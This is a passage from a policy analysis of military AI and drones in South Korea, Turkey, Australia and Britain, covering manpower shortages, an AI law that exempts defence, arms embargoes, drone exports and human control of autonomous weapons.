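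It also plans five centres where soldiers, companies and universities can work on military data in secure rooms. The first opened in October at Pangyo, south of Seoul, and will train humanoid and many-legged robots to clear mines, dispose of bombs and scout for chemicals. Others will cover command and control, naval logistics and automated target recognition for the air force.

| Programme | Purpose | Scale and date |
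|---|---|---|
| Border guard system | Software detects intruders, mobile troops respond | 22,000 soldiers to about 6,000 by around 2040 |
| Cheap expendable drones | Short-range scouting and attack | More than 20,000 by 2030 |
| K-LUCAS | One-way attacks on air defences and distant targets | In service before 2030 |
| "500,000 drone warriors" | Teach every soldier to fly a drone | 11,265 training drones in 2026 |
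| Command system with a language model | Help commanders direct forces in all domains | 24.2 billion won, September 2026 to February 2030 |
| AI platform for secret data | Train and run models on classified material | 21.4 billion won over about 15 months |

The figures in the last two rows come from two 2026 articles by Kang, *242억원 '국방 특화 LLM' 사업 한화·네이버클라우드 컨소시엄 우협 선정* and *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용…국방 AI 플랫폼 고도화 착수*. Together, the two contracts equal about 0.06 per cent of the government's proposed 2027 defence budget of 73.3 trillion won (roughly $50 billion). Software costs much less than fighters and missiles, so a tight budget will not slow it much.

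Many of these machines are for support work rather than combat. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore ordusu, personel sayısının azalmasıyla yapay zeka ve robotik teknolojilerine yöneliyor*, which draws on the Korea Herald, describes army plans for maintenance robots, automated warehouses and self-driving transport. The drone-warrior scheme treats drones as standard equipment for each soldier, like rifles, so it adds pilots rather than replacing them. The ministry is also developing swarms, which need more autonomy because one operator cannot steer dozens of drones at once. By 2040 it plans to have about 30 times as many drones and other uncrewed aircraft as it has now, with a smaller army to fly them.

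### An AI law that leaves out the army

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, exempts AI used solely for defence or national security, in categories set out by presidential decree. The act requires a bank to arrange human supervision of software that screens loan applicants, but it places no such duty on an artillery unit that uses software to rank targets.

Five days later, 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the main opposition filed a bill to fill the gap. They argued that no separate legal basis exists for regulating the development, operation and safety of military AI, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). The ministry wanted the bill passed by the end of the year. Kim's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026) reports that on 6 November the national AI strategy committee was still giving priority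 to drafting a separate defence law.

In the meantime, older rules apply. The arms procurement law requires tests of new weapons, the defence ministry has its own regulations, and the laws of war bind Korean forces whatever tools they use. South Korea has also endorsed non-binding documents, including the American-led 2023 declaration on responsible military AI. A defence AI law would most need to fix the testing rules, because procurement tests suit a gun or a radar better than a model that engineers keep retraining.

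The bill is meant both to promote military AI and to make it safe. Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2026) describes it as promoting AI in defence research, and names Yu Yong-weon of the opposition as one of its two lead sponsors. *국방 AI 골든타임, 핵심은 ‘속도전’…"먼저 통합하는 쪽이 주도권* (Ryu, 2026) reports that in July Yu hosted a conference in parliament where the keynote speaker, the Korean head of the American drone company Shield AI, urged the country to stop delaying. Promotion and safety can go together, since officers will use software sooner if they trust it. But a law that gives both jobs to the same officials leaves them to decide which comes first when a test would delay a delivery.

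### Minutes from the border

Central Seoul is about 40 to 50 kilometres from the border, and roughly half of South Korea's population lives in and around the city. RAND, an American research institute, estimated in 2020 that nearly 6,000 North Korean artillery pieces and rocket launchers could reach major population centres. In its worst case, an hour of firing would kill or injure about 200,000 people. A rocket flying at 600 metres a second covers 50 kilometres in 83 seconds. Nobody can review each incoming rocket in that time, so any defence against such an attack has to work largely automatically.

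Striking the launchers first is a harder problem because people have so little time to be sure. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan, as officials described it in the early 2010s, allowed 30 minutes to destroy a missile on the ground: one to detect it, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to strike. That plan suited liquid-fuelled missiles, which crews often had to fuel in the open. North Korea has since built solid-fuelled missiles that are ready much sooner, so the obvious way to strike faster is to shorten the five minutes before the strike, especially the time for identifying and deciding. Kill Chain is one of three parts of the South's strategy against North Korean missiles, along with missile defence and retaliation. Spending on the three rose 21 per cent in 2026 and would rise another 29 per cent in 2027, a total increase of 56 per cent in two years.

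Small drones pose a different problem. On 26 December 2022 five North Korean drones crossed the border, and one entered the no-fly zone around the presidential office. South Korean forces fired about 100 rounds over several hours and hit none of them, and one of their own light attack aircraft crashed on take-off. The next day the military raised another alarm and later decided it had been tracking a flock of birds. Faster automatic defences would address the failure to shoot down the drones, but they would need careful testing to avoid mistaking birds for drones.

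South Korea's plan to take back wartime command adds a political timetable. The United States has held wartime operational control of South Korean forces since 1950, first through the UN Command and since 1978 through a joint command under an American general. South Korea regained peacetime control in 1994. The two governments postponed the wartime transfer from 2012 to 2015, and in 2014 they replaced the date with conditions. South Korea must be able to lead the combined defence and respond to the North's missiles, and the regional situation must be stable enough.

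President Lee wants the transfer of wartime operational control completed before his term ends in 2030. The defence ministry told parliament that the allies were checking whether the future joint command was fully capable, the second of three stages, and would use the result to set the date. Much of what they are checking is intelligence, surveillance and command, areas where South Korea relies on the United States and where AI promises the most. Because the transfer depends on these checks, the 2030 deadline gives the government a reason to declare AI systems ready early. But American officers take part in the assessment, and few other military AI projects are checked by anyone from outside the country.

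Officials also cite wars elsewhere as a reason to move quickly. Kwak Ki-ho, who heads the state's military AI research institute, pointed to Iran and Ukraine when he called adopting AI a matter of survival (Jeong, 2026, *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제*).

### Do fewer soldiers mean fewer safeguards?

A defence ministry could reasonably reply that replacing missing soldiers is different from racing. The shortage has been visible for decades and the worst of it comes after 2035, so there is time for proper trials. Many of the jobs are dull or dangerous. A mine-clearing robot puts nobody's rights at risk, and a camera can't panic at night as a frightened 20-year-old with a rifle might. Employing more NCOs could also improve human review, because someone with five years' experience is more likely to question a machine's output than a conscript in his eighth month.

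I find this persuasive for logistics, mine clearance and most surveillance.

The case for automation is weaker for anything that shoots, because an army that has replaced its soldiers can't easily stop using a faulty system. With 22,000 border guards, an army can switch off a faulty detector for six months and put people back on the fence. If it has let 16,000 of them go, it would need years to recruit and train replacements. Commanders would be tempted to keep using a system they knew to be unreliable, even without pressure from an enemy.

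Soldiers can also refuse an order. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, many of them held back, which the Constitutional Court later cited as one reason the decree failed. The ministry now wants to add a right to refuse unlawful orders to the law on military service. Each post given to a machine would leave one fewer person who could use that right.

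### The five safeguards in South Korea

Testing looks soundest at the border, where the ministry has promised a review at each stage and has more than a decade to carry them out, and most at risk in the drone programmes. The ministry is speeding up K-LUCAS to have it in service before 2030. It also plans to start fielding small attack drones in 2028 and to have more than 20,000 cheap drones by 2030. No public evidence shows that it has cut a trial short, but the schedule leaves little time to deal with a bad result.

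South Korea has kept human review so far. The sentry guns were deployed at the border with a person in control, according to their maker, and the ministry's plan for 2040 leaves judgement and command to people. A minister could change either policy without asking parliament.

Weapon reviews are the hardest safeguard for outsiders to judge. South Korea has published very little about how it carries out the reviews that the First Additional Protocol requires, and no legal review of the sentry guns appears to be public.

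There is little evidence that South Korea restricts autonomy in the weapons it exports. The country licenses arms sales and belongs to the Arms Trade Treaty, but customers prompted the limits on its best-known autonomous gun.

South Korea has been most active on international rules. It hosted the 2024 REAIM summit, and with the Netherlands it sponsors a yearly UN resolution on military AI. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that 171 states supported the latest version in committee on 30 October, and that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible use. The resolution does not ban or limit any weapon. In 2022, at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, South Korea joined the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan in proposing principles and good practices instead of a treaty. North Korea voted against the first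 UN resolution in 2024, so accepting a stricter text for itself would not have helped South Korea limit its neighbour.

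## Turkey: arms embargoes, home-built drones and exports

Turkey's allies have stopped selling it weapons several times, over Cyprus, the Kurds and a Russian missile system, whereas South Korea buys almost all its imported weapons from one ally and has had little reason to fear a cutoff. In the usual account of the Turkish arms industry, allies withhold a weapon, a Turkish firm builds its own version, and the firm then sells abroad because the Turkish forces cannot buy enough to keep it going. Most of the dates fit this account. The exports matter most for safety, because a government whose arms makers depend on foreign orders has a reason to keep its export limits loose.

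### Fifty years of refusals

| Date | What Turkey could not get | Turkish substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–78 | American arms, after Turkey invaded Cyprus | Radios and other electronics from Aselsan, founded in 1975 |
| About 2010–12 | Armed Predator and Reaper drones from the United States | Bayraktar TB2 drone, delivered to the army from March 2016 |
| July 2019 | F-35 stealth fighters | Kizilelma, an uncrewed jet (first flight December 2022), and Kaan, a crewed fighter (February 2024) |
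| October 2020 | Canadian cameras for drones | Aselsan's CATS camera |
| December 2020 | American export licences for the state procurement agency | Partial at best |

Turkey wanted the Predators and Reapers for its war with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that fought the Turkish state for four decades. In May 2012 President Abdullah Gül said that the Obama administration favoured the sale but still had to persuade Congress, which it never did. The army instead got a home-built drone, the TB2. According to Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a country-by-country list from a British monitoring group, the army received its first six TB2s in March 2016, tested them over the summer and was using them against the PKK by September.

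The F-35 was a bigger loss. Turkey was a partner in the programme and planned to buy about 100 of the aircraft, but in July 2019 it began to receive the S-400, a Russian air defence system. The Congressional Research Service's *Turkey* (2020) explains that the United States then removed Turkey from the programme because the S-400 could compromise the F-35's stealth. Daily radar tracking of the aircraft might reveal how to detect it. Congress also barred any transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400.

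In December 2020 the United States added sanctions under CAATSA, a law that punishes large purchases from Russia's arms industry. The sanctions barred American export licences for the Turkish procurement agency, limited its access to loans, and froze the assets of four of its officials. They did not cover the agency's subsidiaries and affiliates, and one estimate put the value of the business at risk at only about $2 billion. The sanctions hurt most where Turkey had no substitute. Its Kaan fighter uses American engines, and in September 2025 the Turkish foreign minister complained that the licences for them were stuck in Congress.

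The United States may now lift its sanctions on Turkey and sell it the F-35. Pamuk and Hayatsever's *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had promised in July to lift the sanctions. Xinhua's *Trump pledges F-35 sales to Türkiye after Ankara gives up S-400 system* (2026) reported that Trump said on 1 December that Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400 and would get the F-35, though Congress could still block the sale. Son Dakika's *F-35 ve CAATSA yaptırımları Haber Dosyası* (2026), a Turkish news timeline, shows that the sanctions were still in place two days later and that the Greek defence minister opposed the sale.

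Turkey had other reasons besides these refusals to build its own weapons. Turkish engineers had begun work on a large drone, the Anka, in 2004, well before Congress blocked the Reapers. The war with the PKK gave the army a reason to buy drones and a place to try them. Baykar, which makes the TB2, belongs to the family of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's son-in-law, so the firm has always had access to the government. Turkey still imports many weapons. George and colleagues found that its imports of major arms fell by only 9.7 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, so home production has replaced some kinds of weapon but not others.

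### A camera from Ontario

The Canadian case shows the effects and limits of an embargo in the most detail. A TB2 drone carries a camera turret under its body, which the operator uses to find a target and mark it with a laser that guides the bomb. In the drone's early years, every TB2 used a turret made in Ontario by L3Harris Wescam, according to *Canada again shipping UAV sensors to Türkiye* by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares. The group estimates that Canada sold Turkey up to C$301 million of these sensors between 2017 and early 2020.

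Canada stopped issuing new permits in October 2019, after Turkey sent troops into north-eastern Syria, and began to allow exceptions the following April. In September 2020, Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region in the Caucasus, with TB2s it had ordered from Turkey that June. Armenian officials published a photograph of a camera from a wrecked drone, showing its serial number. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, held an inquiry. Its *Final report* says that Wescam looked up the number and found that it had delivered the camera that September, only weeks before the drone was wrecked, under a permit that named the Turkish navy as the user.

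Project Ploughshares argues that this would almost certainly not have happened if Canada had kept its 2019 restrictions. The one camera that investigators traced is evidence against that claim, because Canada had approved its permit in September 2019, a month before the restrictions began. The restrictions left existing permits valid, and exports under such permits can continue to supply a war for a year.

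Canada suspended the permits on 5 October 2020 and cancelled 29 of them in April 2021, including 25 for Wescam cameras (Al-Monitor, 2021). Canadian sensor exports to Turkey fell to zero. Baykar kept selling drones, with the Turkish-made camera as an alternative, and six more countries acquired TB2s in 2022.

But Turkey kept asking for the Canadian camera and used its vote on Sweden's entry to NATO as leverage. Canada lifted the ban in January 2024, and Canadian firms shipped up to C$123 million of sensors between June 2024 and March 2025. Turkish officials had called the home-made camera a perfectly good replacement, which makes it unclear why they tried so hard to get the Canadian one back. The ban probably made the drones somewhat worse, or slower to build, for three years, but it did not stop anyone who wanted them from getting them.

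### Why Baykar sells abroad

A drone costs a lot to design and much less to build. Suppose the design costs $500 million and each drone costs $3 million to build. If the home army buys 100, each must sell for $8 million to cover the total cost. If foreign armies buy another 400, the break-even price falls to $4 million, and the engineers have work after the home order is complete. Baykar fits this pattern, and says that exports have brought in 83 per cent of its revenue since 2003.

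Turkey's defence exports rose from $5.5 billion in 2023 to $7.1 billion in 2024, according to Soliman, and Baykar earned $1.8 billion of the 2024 total, about a quarter. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's share in global arms exports rises between 2021-25* (2026) reports exports of $1.11 billion in the first two months of 2026, 35 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024) finds that the government considers drone sales increasingly important for the growth of the whole defence industry.

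A Turkish official who refuses a buyer therefore weakens the company that Turkey's own forces rely on. An American official who blocks a drone sale faces much less of this pressure, because the Pentagon buys enough to keep its suppliers in business. No public record shows a Turkish official approving a doubtful sale for this reason. But allies' earlier refusals to sell arms to Turkey strengthen the incentive, since a government that expects to be cut off again will want to keep its own factories busy.

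### What the machines do without a person

Turkish firms sell weapons with very different degrees of autonomy, and sales figures often mix them together.

| System | What it is | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar TB2 | Propeller drone that carries about 150 kg | Takes off, cruises and lands | Chooses the target, holds the laser on it, fires |
| Akinci | Larger drone that carries about 1,500 kg | The same | The same, often by satellite link |
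| Kizilelma | Jet-powered uncrewed fighter | Takes off and lands; flies close to other aircraft in tests | Supervises from the ground and authorises attacks |
| Kargu | Loitering munition with four rotors, about 7 kg | Flies to an area, recognises objects and follows a target | Approves the attack, according to its maker |

The Akinci, like the TB2, is remotely piloted. As far as anyone outside Baykar can tell, the Kizilelma is not an autonomous weapon either. In a November 2025 test it shot down a jet-powered target drone with an air-to-air missile, and nothing Baykar published about the test suggests that software chose the target.

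However, its job will make human control harder to keep. A signal sent through a high-orbit satellite takes about a quarter of a second to reach the ground, so the pilot's video and the command sent in reply add about half a second of delay, on top of the pilot's reaction time. That delay hardly matters when a TB2 circles over a parked truck, but in a fight between two jets it would give an air force good reason to let the aircraft react by itself.

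### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim about a Turkish autonomous weapon comes from a UN panel that monitors the arms embargo on Libya. In March 2021 the panel reported on fighting the previous spring, when Turkey helped the government in Tripoli drive back the forces of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. It said that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. It also said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Newspapers around the world then reported that a robot might have killed people on its own for the first time.

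The panel's words do not establish that. They describe what the weapon could do, not what it did in any particular attack. Because of the "or", readers cannot tell whether a Kargu-2 or a piloted drone hit a given convoy. The sentence also describes the attacks as remote, which suggests an operator. The panel did not name anyone killed by a Kargu-2. It had photographs of a Kargu-2 found in Libya, but wreckage alone cannot show whether a person approved the attack.

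STM, the state-linked company that makes the Kargu, denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. STM had an interest in saying so, and its earlier marketing had promoted autonomous attack. The denial and the marketing could both be accurate if the software can select and attack targets on its own but STM ships it with a step that requires an operator's approval. Whether the Kargu is an autonomous weapon would then depend on the buyer's settings.

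The Libyan case proves that a loitering munition with this capability, or something close to it, reached a war zone under a UN arms embargo, but not that it killed anyone autonomously. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia in 2026 is better because investigators there could examine the software.

### Who sells to whom

The fullest public count of military drone transfers is the *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington research institute. It covers 633 transfers, including gifts and leases, between 1995 and 1 September 2023. Most of them did not involve armed drones. From 2018 onwards, Turkey, China and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made about 45 of these sales (65 per cent), China about 18 (26 per cent) and the United States about 6 (8 per cent). From the same data, JNS counts 47 armed-drone transfers by Turkey since 1995, 34 by China,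 12 by the United States and 8 by Iran, so nearly all of Turkey's came after 2017.

These figures count deals, not aircraft, so the Maldives' purchase of three TB2s counts as much as Poland's purchase of 24. Almost all of the drones are also flown by remote pilots.

According to Drone Wars, 24 countries acquired their first armed drones from Turkey between the start of 2021 and November 2026, and another eight that already had armed drones also bought Turkish ones. The count covers only larger reusable drones, not those that destroy themselves in the attack.

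Turkey looks much smaller in the figures for all major arms, partly because SIPRI weights each weapon by its military value, and a frigate counts for far more than a TB2. In the table, the first three rows come from George and colleagues, and the drone rows come mainly from Drone Wars and JNS.

| | Turkey | Israel | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world exports of major arms, 2021–25 | 1.8% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
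| Change in volume since 2016–20 | +122% | +56% | +24% |
| Share of exports that went to the three largest buyers | 36% | 58% | 86% |
| Reusable armed drones | Largest seller | Sells some, including to Germany | None yet; plans to build an American model, with deliveries from 2028 |
| Loitering munitions | Sells the Kargu and others | Largest seller | Minor |

The third row helps explain why Turkey matters more to the spread of weapons than its 1.8 per cent share suggests. Poland alone took 58 per cent of South Korea's exports, whereas Turkey has many customers, most of them small. In sub-Saharan Africa, Turkey supplied 11 per cent of major arms, just behind Russia.

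The clearest example of an autonomous weapon is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from around 1990. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives on the radar without an operator approving the target. Reported buyers include China, India, South Korea and Turkey. The Harpy has drawn less alarm than the Kargu because civilians are rarely near an air defence radar, while a weapon that recognises people or vehicles could make mistakes almost anywhere. Later Israeli models such as the Harop send video to an operator, who can choose the target or call off the attack. Azerbaijan used Harops in its 2020 war with Armenia, and CNAS dates the surge of interest in loitering munitions to that war.

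An embargo also led Israel to build up its own arms industry, but Israel became a different kind of exporter from Turkey. France, then Israel's main supplier, cut off its arms supplies in 1967, and Israeli firms went on to build their own fighters and later their own drones. These firms also depend on exports, but Israel's reliance on American aid gives Washington influence over which countries they sell to. In 2005, for example, Washington pressed Israel not to upgrade the Harpy drones it had sold to China. The sanctions and refusals of the past decade have left Washington with less of that influence over Turkey.

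### The promises buyers make

Exporters normally ask a buyer to sign an end-use statement before they deliver weapons. The buyer says who will use the weapons and for what, and promises not to pass them on without the seller's consent. Some governments send inspectors after delivery. The seller's main sanction is to stop supplying parts and ammunition.

The Canadian inquiry shows how narrowly an assurance can be read. Officials concluded that Baykar had kept its promise not to "divert, re-export or transfer" the cameras. They reasoned that a camera is re-exported only if it leaves the country in the state in which it arrived, and Baykar had built the cameras into drones, which are new products. However, they judged that the Turkish government's conduct could be interpreted as breaking a similar promise it had made in March 2020. When the minister cancelled the permits, he went further and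 said publicly that the use of the cameras was not consistent with Turkey's assurances (Global Affairs Canada, *Statement from Minister Garneau to announce the cancellation of export permits*, 2021).

The officials also found credible evidence of Canadian sensors in the Nagorno-Karabakh war, and thought Turkish drones had most likely carried them in Libya and Syria. Yet they saw no "substantial risk", the threshold in Canadian law, that further exports would undermine peace or contribute to serious violations of the laws of war. If the Arms Trade Treaty leaves this much to the judgement of a party such as Canada, it constrains Turkey and Israel even less, because they have signed but not ratified it.

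Turkey licenses its arms exports, but Dumanlar (2025) writes in *The New Arms Race* that it often attaches fewer political conditions than Western suppliers, which attracts governments with few other options. In 2023 UN investigators asked Turkey about TB2 drones in Somalia, which was then under an arms embargo. Turkey answered that the drones belonged to its own base in Mogadishu and that it had delivered none to the Somali authorities. If that is true, Somali officials did not have to sign any conditions on the drones' use.

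Turkey belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement whose members should almost never export missiles or drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The TB2 is far too small for that rule to apply. The Akinci can carry about three times that weight, and Turkey has sold it to Mali, Burkina Faso and Ethiopia, among others. The United States, also a member, loosened its own interpretation of the rule for slower drones in 2020.

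None of these conditions deals well with software. A remotely piloted drone already has a camera, a radio and an autopilot. Making it autonomous requires a program that recognises targets, an onboard computer to run it, and a connection that lets the program steer the drone and release the weapon. Workshops in Ukraine do much of this with small drones and cheap parts. On a munition that already recognises objects, the change may be as small as removing the step that asks for approval. DoDAAM's sentry gun relied on a password for this step.

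Larger drones are harder to alter because the maker controls the code. A customer would need Baykar's help, or enough access to work out how to change the code itself. Some customers are getting closer to that access. Saudi Arabia has an agreement to produce the Akinci jointly, Kazakhstan signed a similar agreement for the Anka in May 2026, and Morocco is to have a Baykar maintenance plant.

An end-use statement describes a product as it is when sold. A camera built into a drone counts as a new product, but a drone with new software counts as the same product, even if it now chooses its own targets. Sellers could forbid such changes and, as phone makers do, design the drone to reject any software the maker has not signed. There is no public evidence that Turkey, Israel or South Korea requires this.

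### Would the buyers have gone to China or Iran?

Turkish exporters can argue that a refusal would only send the customer elsewhere. The best evidence for this is that several buyers have turned to more than one supplier. Ethiopia reportedly used Chinese, Turkish and Iranian armed drones in the same war, and Algeria, Morocco, Nigeria, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia have all dealt with both China and Turkey. Drone Wars' *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) notes that Chinese exports of armed drones tailed off as Turkey took over the market, and CNAS blames American restraint for the rise of both Chinese and Turkish competitors. Turkey's own history also supports the argument, since it did not give up on armed drones when Congress refused it Reapers.

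The timing weakens this defence, though. By the CNAS count, Chinese sales peaked in 2014, when Turkey had no armed drone to sell, so China was losing customers before Turkey could have taken them. Quality may have been one reason. Jordan was so unhappy with its Chinese CH-4s that it put them up for sale. In 2021, many governments may have been choosing between a cheap drone that worked and no drone.

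Total drone transfers to Africa also grew. Of the 84 since 1995 in the CNAS data, 51 took place after the start of 2020, and a significant number of those were TB2s. If Turkey had merely replaced China, the total should have stayed roughly flat. Part of the growth came from demand. Insurgencies were spreading in the Sahel, and generals had seen videos of TB2s destroying armour, though those videos were themselves a result of Turkish supply.

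The defence that buyers would otherwise have gone to China or Iran fails for some of them. Albania, Croatia, Poland and Romania are NATO members that got their first armed drones from Turkey. Without Turkey, they would probably have bought American drones later and at a higher price, or gone without. Their purchases also cause the least concern. The defence is most convincing for governments such as Ethiopia's, which were already seeking arms from many suppliers.

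Refusing to sell drones still has some value because it can delay the buyer. Turkey needed several years to replace the American drones it could not buy, and a poorer state might need longer. A seller with a better and cheaper product can also ask for something in return, such as training in the laws of war or a report after each strike. A buyer's threat to choose Chinese drones instead is weaker when it prefers the TB2.

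### Do more drones deter attack?

Supporters of wider supply argue that a small state with armed drones is harder to attack. ProPublica quotes Richard Speier, who helped negotiate the missile regime, warning about how much a state can now do on a small budget. The same capability also appeals to countries with stronger neighbours.

Libya offers some support. Turkish drones helped to save the government in Tripoli in 2020, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire that October. Elsewhere the record is poor. Ukraine had TB2s from 2019 and used one against Russian-backed separatists in October 2021. Russia invaded four months later. In September 2022, fighting broke out on Kyrgyzstan's border with Tajikistan the day after the Kyrgyz president opened a base for the country's new TB2s. These cases do not settle the question, because nobody can count the attacks that drones prevented, but they do show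 that owning the drones is not enough to prevent fighting.

The TB2 is a poor deterrent against a strong army. It is slow, and sightings of Ukrainian TB2s almost stopped once Russia had organised its air defences over Ukraine. It works best against opponents who cannot shoot it down, which for many buyers means rebels at home. In August 2022 Burkina Faso's army admitted that air strikes had killed up to 37 civilians, and victims said the aircraft were drones. In January 2026 a drone strike by Niger's forces hit a crowded market and killed 17 civilians. Remote pilots presumably chose the targets in both cases, since neither country is known to have autonomous weapons.

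Drones also make it easier to strike across a border, because no pilot can be killed or captured. Algeria accused Morocco of killing three people in a 2021 attack on trucks. A human rights group accused Djibouti of wounding three civilians inside Ethiopia in January 2026, and in October Niger accused Chad of a drone attack on its territory, which Chad denied. Morocco, Djibouti and Chad had all bought Turkish drones. None of these incidents led to a war, but without drones, a government unwilling to risk a jet and its crew might not have attacked at all.

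## Australia and Britain: how dependence on the United States sets the pace

Australia and Britain each buy about 85 per cent of their imported major arms from the United States, and neither has faced an arms embargo like the one Turkey faced. Four aspects of this dependence affect how quickly they field military AI. Their forces must be able to fight alongside American ones, and their governments fear that Washington will abandon them. American suppliers can limit or withdraw what they sell. Both countries also import American safeguards along with American weapons and software.

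The need to work with American forces and the fear of being abandoned by the United States mostly lead Australia and Britain to field military AI faster. A supplier's ability to withdraw its technology could slow them down, but so far it has mainly persuaded ministers to spend more at home. Safeguards imported from the United States can slow or speed up fielding, depending on how careful the Pentagon is, and in 2026 the Pentagon is prioritising speed.

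### Keeping up with American forces

Suppose an American drone spots a missile launcher, and the nearest gun that can reach it is British. The two armies' software has to use the same data formats and encryption, and British officers have to approve the target before the launcher drives off. If the British need ten minutes and an American battery needs two, the American commander will soon stop asking them. An ally can therefore feel pressure to shorten human review even if nobody has told it to.

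Much of the interoperability work happens under AUKUS, a 2021 pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. The pact is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but its second part covers technology such as AI, undersea drones, hypersonic missiles and quantum sensors. In April 2023, at Upavon in southern England, the three countries ran their drones and ground vehicles as a single swarm to find and track military targets. Engineers retrained the AI models while the drones were flying and exchanged models between the countries.

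That would complicate legal review if the swarm were armed. A lawyer in Canberra who had approved a drone would have to decide whether the approval still held when, that afternoon, engineers in England had changed how it recognised tanks.

More recent AUKUS work does involve weapons. In September 2026 Britain and the United States fired a heavyweight torpedo from Excalibur, a 12-metre undersea drone built in Plymouth. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the test as the first time either country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel. The United States and Australia had developed the torpedo together, so all three members contributed.

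The same announcement launched a British-American partnership on AI and autonomy. It pairs Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and its stated aim is "accelerating the delivery of trusted, interoperable capabilities". The government has published little about how the two offices will determine whether a system can be trusted.

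The wish for interoperability with the United States has also slowed things down by tightening one of the five safeguards, limits on exports. The United States long required a licence for many transfers of military technology, even to close allies. It has exempted most transfers to Australia and Britain since September 2024, but it first wanted both countries to have comparable controls of their own. That year Australia made it an offence to pass controlled technology to citizens of many other countries without a permit, even inside Australia. The law was meant to protect American secrets, however, and does not stop Australia selling a badly tested weapon to an approved buyer.

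### Afraid of being abandoned

In 1984 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that every ally has to balance the fear of abandonment, in which its partner fails to help it, against the fear of entrapment, in which its partner drags it into a war it does not want. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other, since a state that moves closer to its protector is more likely to end up in the protector's wars.

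Australia has long worried that its allies will abandon it. *NDS 2026* (2026), an article in The Strategist, a Canberra research institute's commentary site, traces the worry through the fall of Singapore in 1942, President Nixon's 1969 speech in Guam and Britain's withdrawal from east of Suez. Australia formally adopted the principle of self-reliance in its 1976 defence white paper. The most recent scare came in June 2025, when the Pentagon began reviewing whether AUKUS suited American interests. The review lasted until December.

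British governments have had less practice than Australian ones at planning for a reduced American commitment. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Fortress Europe thinks the unthinkable* (2026) said that Britain had never really had to consider one, and that the first note on the whiteboard in every British defence review is "US primacy".

A government that fears its protector will abandon it can spend more to please that protector or prepare to fight alone, and both involve buying weapons sooner. Australia is trying to do both. It will spend around A$425 billion over a decade and seek "greater self-reliance over the longer term" under the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy*, released on 16 April 2026. Yet the strategy also calls the alliance with the United States "fundamental", according to The Strategist's *National Defence Strategy 2026*. Defence Minister Richard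 Marles told SBS that self-reliance "should not be confused with military self sufficiency". The Trump administration wants Australia to spend much more than the 2.3 to 2.4 per cent of GDP it plans for 2033–34, according to Open Forum's *Send in the drones*.

Uncrewed weapons suit a worried government because they can be delivered quickly. Australia does not expect its first nuclear-powered submarine until the early 2030s, whereas its large undersea drone went from contract to first prototype in about two years.

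| Programme | Maker | Money | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost Bat (MQ-28A), a jet drone that flies with crewed aircraft | Boeing's Australian arm | About A$1.4bn more announced in December 2025, including six operational aircraft | First flight February 2021; shot down a target drone December 2025; service planned for about 2028 |
| Ghost Shark, an extra-large undersea drone | Anduril's Australian arm | A$140m for joint development, then A$1.7bn over five years from September 2025 | Contract 2022; first prototype April 2024; first production vehicle due January 2026 |
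| Speartooth, a smaller undersea drone | C2 Robotics of Melbourne | Part of the undersea drone budget | Government confirmed plans for a fleet in April 2026 |

Uncrewed systems are a small part of Australia's defence budget. The Nightly's *Billions for new Australian military drones to fight wars*, written just before the strategy came out, forecast up to A$15 billion for uncrewed platforms over the decade, or about 3.5 per cent of the total. Defence Connect's *2026 National Defence Strategy* puts undersea drones at A$4.8 to 5.8 billion, roughly a twentieth of the A$94 to 130 billion set aside for undersea warfare, most of which is for submarines (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). The effort is proportionally greater in research, where autonomous systems and AI are two of the six priorities in the Australian Department of Defence's *Launch of the 2026 Defence Innovation, Science and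 Technology Strategy* (2026).

The table also shows that Australia's self-reliance is limited. Boeing and Anduril are American companies, though their Australian staff do much of the design and building. If the United States withheld parts or software, Australia would have the factories but might not have everything it needs to keep them running.

### Have Australia's reviews stopped anything?

Australia reviews new weapons under the First Additional Protocol, and in 2018 it described its procedure to the other governments at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. A year later it described human control as a "system of control" that builds up through design, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and a check after the attack, and does not depend on a person approving each shot.

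The approach suits weapons that a person cannot supervise continuously, and Ghost Shark may become one. Radio waves barely travel through seawater, so an operator on shore cannot continuously monitor a submerged drone. The Australian government says Ghost Shark will be able to carry out strikes. If it attacks while out of contact, people will have to decide beforehand which ships it may sink, and its software will have to recognise them. A Ghost Bat is easier to supervise. In the December 2025 test, the crew of a command aircraft authorised it to fire.

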